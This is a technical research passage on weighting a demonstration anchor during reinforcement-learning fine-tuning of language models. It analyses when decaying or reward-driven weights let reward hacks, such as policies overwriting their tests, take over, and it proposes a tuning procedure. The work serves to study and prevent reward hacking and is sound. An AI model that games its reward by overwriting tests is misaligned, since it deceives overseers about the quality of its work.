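| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 56.2 | 78.5 | 2,444 |

CHORD-μ's answers were almost as long as the demonstrations and copied DeepSeek-R1's habit of thinking aloud. The researchers regard this as a fault, but a developer who wants a policy to write as people do might want this effect. It also shows that a heavy early weight can have a lasting influence on style, at least when the reward does little to reverse it. Hacks differ from style in this respect because the reward favours them.

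Without φ, every constant μ did worse than the decaying one. Values of 0.1 and 0.5 held back learning, while 0.02 gave no significant gain over GRPO alone. With a base model, however, reward rose steadily at a constant μ of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the base model having no settled way of answering that the demonstrations could disrupt.

With φ, the schedule for μ mattered much less. Raising μ from 0 to 0.3 and then lowering it gave slightly higher rewards during training than holding it at 0.1, but there was little difference by the end.

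The choice of token weights mattered more. In a shorter mathematics experiment, CHORD-φ scored 59.7 on AMC problems, while GRPO alone scored 55.0. Training on only the 5% of tokens where the policy was most uncertain gave 58.8. Focal loss, which gives the most weight to improbable tokens, reduced the score to 34.4. This is a problem for an anchor, because when the policy has lost a good habit, the tokens that make up that habit are improbable under the policy.

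The researchers also tried demonstrations from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker model whose style was closer to the policy's. On tool use, CHORD-μ improved from 77.6 to 78.1 and SFT followed by GRPO from 76.1 to 77.7, while CHORD-φ hardly changed. The best weight therefore depends on how much the demonstrations differ from the policy's own writing. A developer who replaces model-written demonstrations with human ones should expect to tune the weight again.

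None of these experiments measured reward hacking, and a calculation suggests that φ would weaken the anchor against it. Suppose that one token decides between honest work and a hack, and that the policy hacks with probability p. With φ, honest demonstrations push the log-odds of hacking down by w · p²(1 − p), instead of w · p. The reward still pushes them up by D · p(1 − p), where D is the hack's advantage in reward. The two balance at

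p = D/w

If D = 0.5, a weight of 0.5 eliminates the hack under the ordinary loss. With φ, the policy hacks every time at that weight, 50% of the time at a weight of 1, and 10% of the time at a weight of 5. φ almost removes the honest token's influence when the policy gives that token a probability near 1, as it does while the hack is rare, or near 0, as it does once the hack is common. A developer who knows where hacks begin could use φ for most of the demonstration and the ordinary loss at those points.

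### Weights that decay

Under the earlier formula for the loss without φ, p = 1 − w/D, with D = 0.5, the hacking rate rises from zero to 80% as the weight decays from 0.5 to 0.1. The rate depends only on the current weight, so the stronger anchor at the start does not affect the final rate.

*ANCHOR* (2026) found a similar loss of influence with KL penalties. It compared starting penalty weights of 0.5 and 2.0 for policies first trained on stored data. The larger weight kept the policy closer to its starting behaviour early on, but the gap narrowed as both weights decayed.

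CHORD-μ's schedule covers a much wider range. It uses GRPO's scaled rewards, for which the balance is at p = 1/(1 + w²). Ignoring differences in length, the hacking rate at that balance is about 1% when μ is 0.9 and 99.7% when μ is 0.05. A real policy would take time to reach these rates because it first has to sample the hack, and a short run might end before it does.

This schedule, like Rajeswaran and colleagues' fading weight, is designed to speed up learning, and it removes the anchor just when the reward determines almost all of the update. A safer schedule would start above the weight needed to prevent the hack and decay to that weight instead of towards zero.

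### Weights that respond to training

A controller adjusts the weight according to some measurement of the run. Its effect on hacking depends on which measurement it uses.

On tool use, Zhang and colleagues tried setting the anchor's weight μ to max(0, τ − average reward). A threshold τ of 0.5 scored 78.1, slightly above the fixed decay schedule, but a threshold of 0.7 scored only 75.6. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* uses a similar rule, setting the weight to one minus the ratio of average reward to maximum reward. Both rules remove the anchor when the policy successfully hacks the reward. If a policy's average reward rises from 0.2 to the maximum of 1 because it has learned to overwrite the tests, the first rule with τ = 0.5 lowers the weight from 0.3 to 0, and the second lowers it from 0.8 to 0.

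Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, instead derive a weight from the noise in the two gradients:

μ = ( α · Δ² + σᵣ² ) / ( Δ² + σₛ² + σᵣ² )

The noise is σₛ² for SFT and σᵣ² for reinforcement learning, Δ² measures how much the gradients disagree, and α is the share that SFT should have without noise. A noisier reward signal therefore gives the demonstrations more weight. A second rule raises α when KL divergence exceeds a target, and μ can change by at most 0.01 per step. In practice, μ fell from about 0.85 to 0.15.

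On the AMC problems, the noise-based weight scored 65.8 alone and 67.2 when combined with φ, compared with 62.1 for a constant weight. The scores for CHORD-φ and GRPO match those in Zhang and colleagues' paper exactly, so the two papers probably share measurements. The researchers interpret sudden increases in answer length under other schedules as a sign of reward hacking. But they used very long demonstrations, taken from the same collection as Zhang and colleagues', so the increases could also come from imitation.

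This controller could weaken once a hack spreads. When every attempt passes, the rewards in each group are equal and the estimate of σᵣ² falls to zero. With α = 0.75 and the other quantities at 1, μ then falls from 0.58 to 0.38. Raising α to its upper limit of 0.95 brings μ back only to 0.48.

*AMFT* (He, Feng and Li, 2025) adjusts μ to improve the reward on held-out problems, and also adjusts it for entropy. If the held-out problems use the same faulty tests, this controller will lower μ, because honest demonstrations reduce the reward. The entropy term is also worth checking before implementation, since the paper's text calls for a larger μ when entropy is high, but the printed formula lowers it.

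The early KL controller that Lambert describes responds in the right direction:

e = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 )

b_new = b · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The penalty weight b can rise by at most 2% per update, so it can grow only about fivefold in 80 updates. Wong and colleagues' policies learned to overwrite their tests in about that time, so a controller that started with a very low weight might respond too slowly.

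| Rule for the weight | Response when a hack takes over |
|---|---|
| Constant | None |
| Decay with training steps, as in CHORD-μ | Keeps falling to its final value |
| Threshold minus average reward | Falls, possibly to zero |
| Gradient noise, in Hu and colleagues | Probably falls as rewards become equal |
| Reward on held-out problems, in He and colleagues' AMFT | Falls if the same hack works there |
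| KL target, as Lambert describes it | Rises if the hack takes the policy beyond the target |

A developer could adapt the KL controller to an anchor dataset by raising the anchor's weight when the loss on held-out demonstrations exceeds a target. The average loss would be a poor signal, though, because even frequent hacking barely changes it. A more sensitive signal would be the probability of the honest choice at the points where hacks begin.

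### Evidence for dropping the data

Research in robotics suggests that a policy need not keep its original data at all. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied policies that learn first from stored experience and then from new attempts. But when they removed the stored data at the start of the second stage, policies trained with existing methods often lost what they had learned. On one simulated kitchen task, policies trained with two of the three methods fell to almost no successes and never recovered.

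They traced the problem to the value function, a network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. It gave unfamiliar actions very low estimates, and training on those estimates lowered others. Stored data prevented this at first but slowed learning later.

Warm-Start RL first has the frozen starting policy collect 5,000 steps of new experience, then continues training only on new experience. In simulation, it learned about as fast as, or faster than, methods that kept the stored data. On a real robot arm, it raised successful peg insertions from 13 to 20 out of 20 attempts in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. A competing method that used the stored data still had no successes after 50 minutes.

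This result doesn't carry over directly to on-policy training of language models. Warm-Start RL is off-policy, so it reuses experience from earlier versions of the policy, and it depends on a value function, which GRPO doesn't have. The stored data for the robot came from an earlier reinforcement learning run, not from people. The researchers showed that a policy can discard old data and still learn to earn more reward, but they weren't trying to keep its behaviour human-like and did not test reward hacking.

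Even for performance, whether keeping the data helps depends on the data. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) predicted that keeping the data would help more when its average reward was higher than that of the policy trained on it, and that preserving the policy would help more when it was lower. The results matched the prediction in 45 of 63 settings and were the opposite in three. By this rule, human solutions that all pass would be worth keeping for a coding model that passes 20% of its problems. But the rule is based only on reward, so it can't be used to tell when the data has stopped being useful against drift.

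### A procedure for tuning the weight

Some methods avoid this choice, such as Rita and colleagues' reward for matching a demonstration's score. For a supervised loss, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Set aside about a tenth of the demonstrations, including some for problems where a hack is possible.
2. Run a few batches with a coefficient of 1 and record the size of each gradient separately.
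3. Train without an anchor until hacking is common, and record when it begins.
4. Choose constant coefficients that make the anchor's initial pull about 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 times the reward's. Add one near D if its value is known, and train well past the step at which hacking began without an anchor.
5. Repeat the best two or three settings with at least five random seeds, and compare each with a schedule that starts higher and decays to the same weight.
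6. Test the chosen setting again after any change to the learning rate, the problems or the number of outputs per problem.

The last step matters because a weight that works in one run may fail in another. *SimHack* (2026) records the first training step at which at least half of a policy's outputs are hacks. Changing the learning rate, the number of outputs or the order of the problems changed how hacking developed, even with the same starting policy. A policy that hacked more often before training could also take longer to reach that point.

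For each run, the developer should plot the proxy reward, true reward, hacking rate, older abilities and distance from human outputs over time. The same plots should include the sizes of both gradients and the loss on training and held-out demonstrations. The developer should also plot hacking against true reward, as in the earlier comparison of training arms, with one curve per weight.

A faster rise in reward does not by itself justify a lower weight. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a weaker KL penalty towards the initial image generator sped up training, but a stronger one usually gave better-looking images.

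| Problem | Signs | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Too little weight | The proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls; hacking starts later than without an anchor but becomes just as common, or returns as the weight decays | A higher weight, or a higher final weight |
| Too much weight | The true reward rises less than with a lower weight; outputs copy the demonstrations' length and phrasing even where that doesn't help; older abilities decline | A lower weight, token weights, or demonstrations closer to the policy's style |
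| Memorised demonstrations | Loss keeps falling on the training demonstrations but rises on held-out ones; the policy hacks much less on demonstrated problems than on similar new ones | More demonstrations, or fewer passes through them |

An anchor can fail even if its coefficient stays the same, because the policy can memorise the demonstrations. The tokens of a memorised demonstration already have probabilities close to one, so they have almost no effect on the update. Raising the coefficient then mostly speeds up memorisation of the rest. The policy memorises small datasets quickly. With Zhang and colleagues' batch sizes, a full run would go through the demonstrations about 19 times in both mathematics and tool use.
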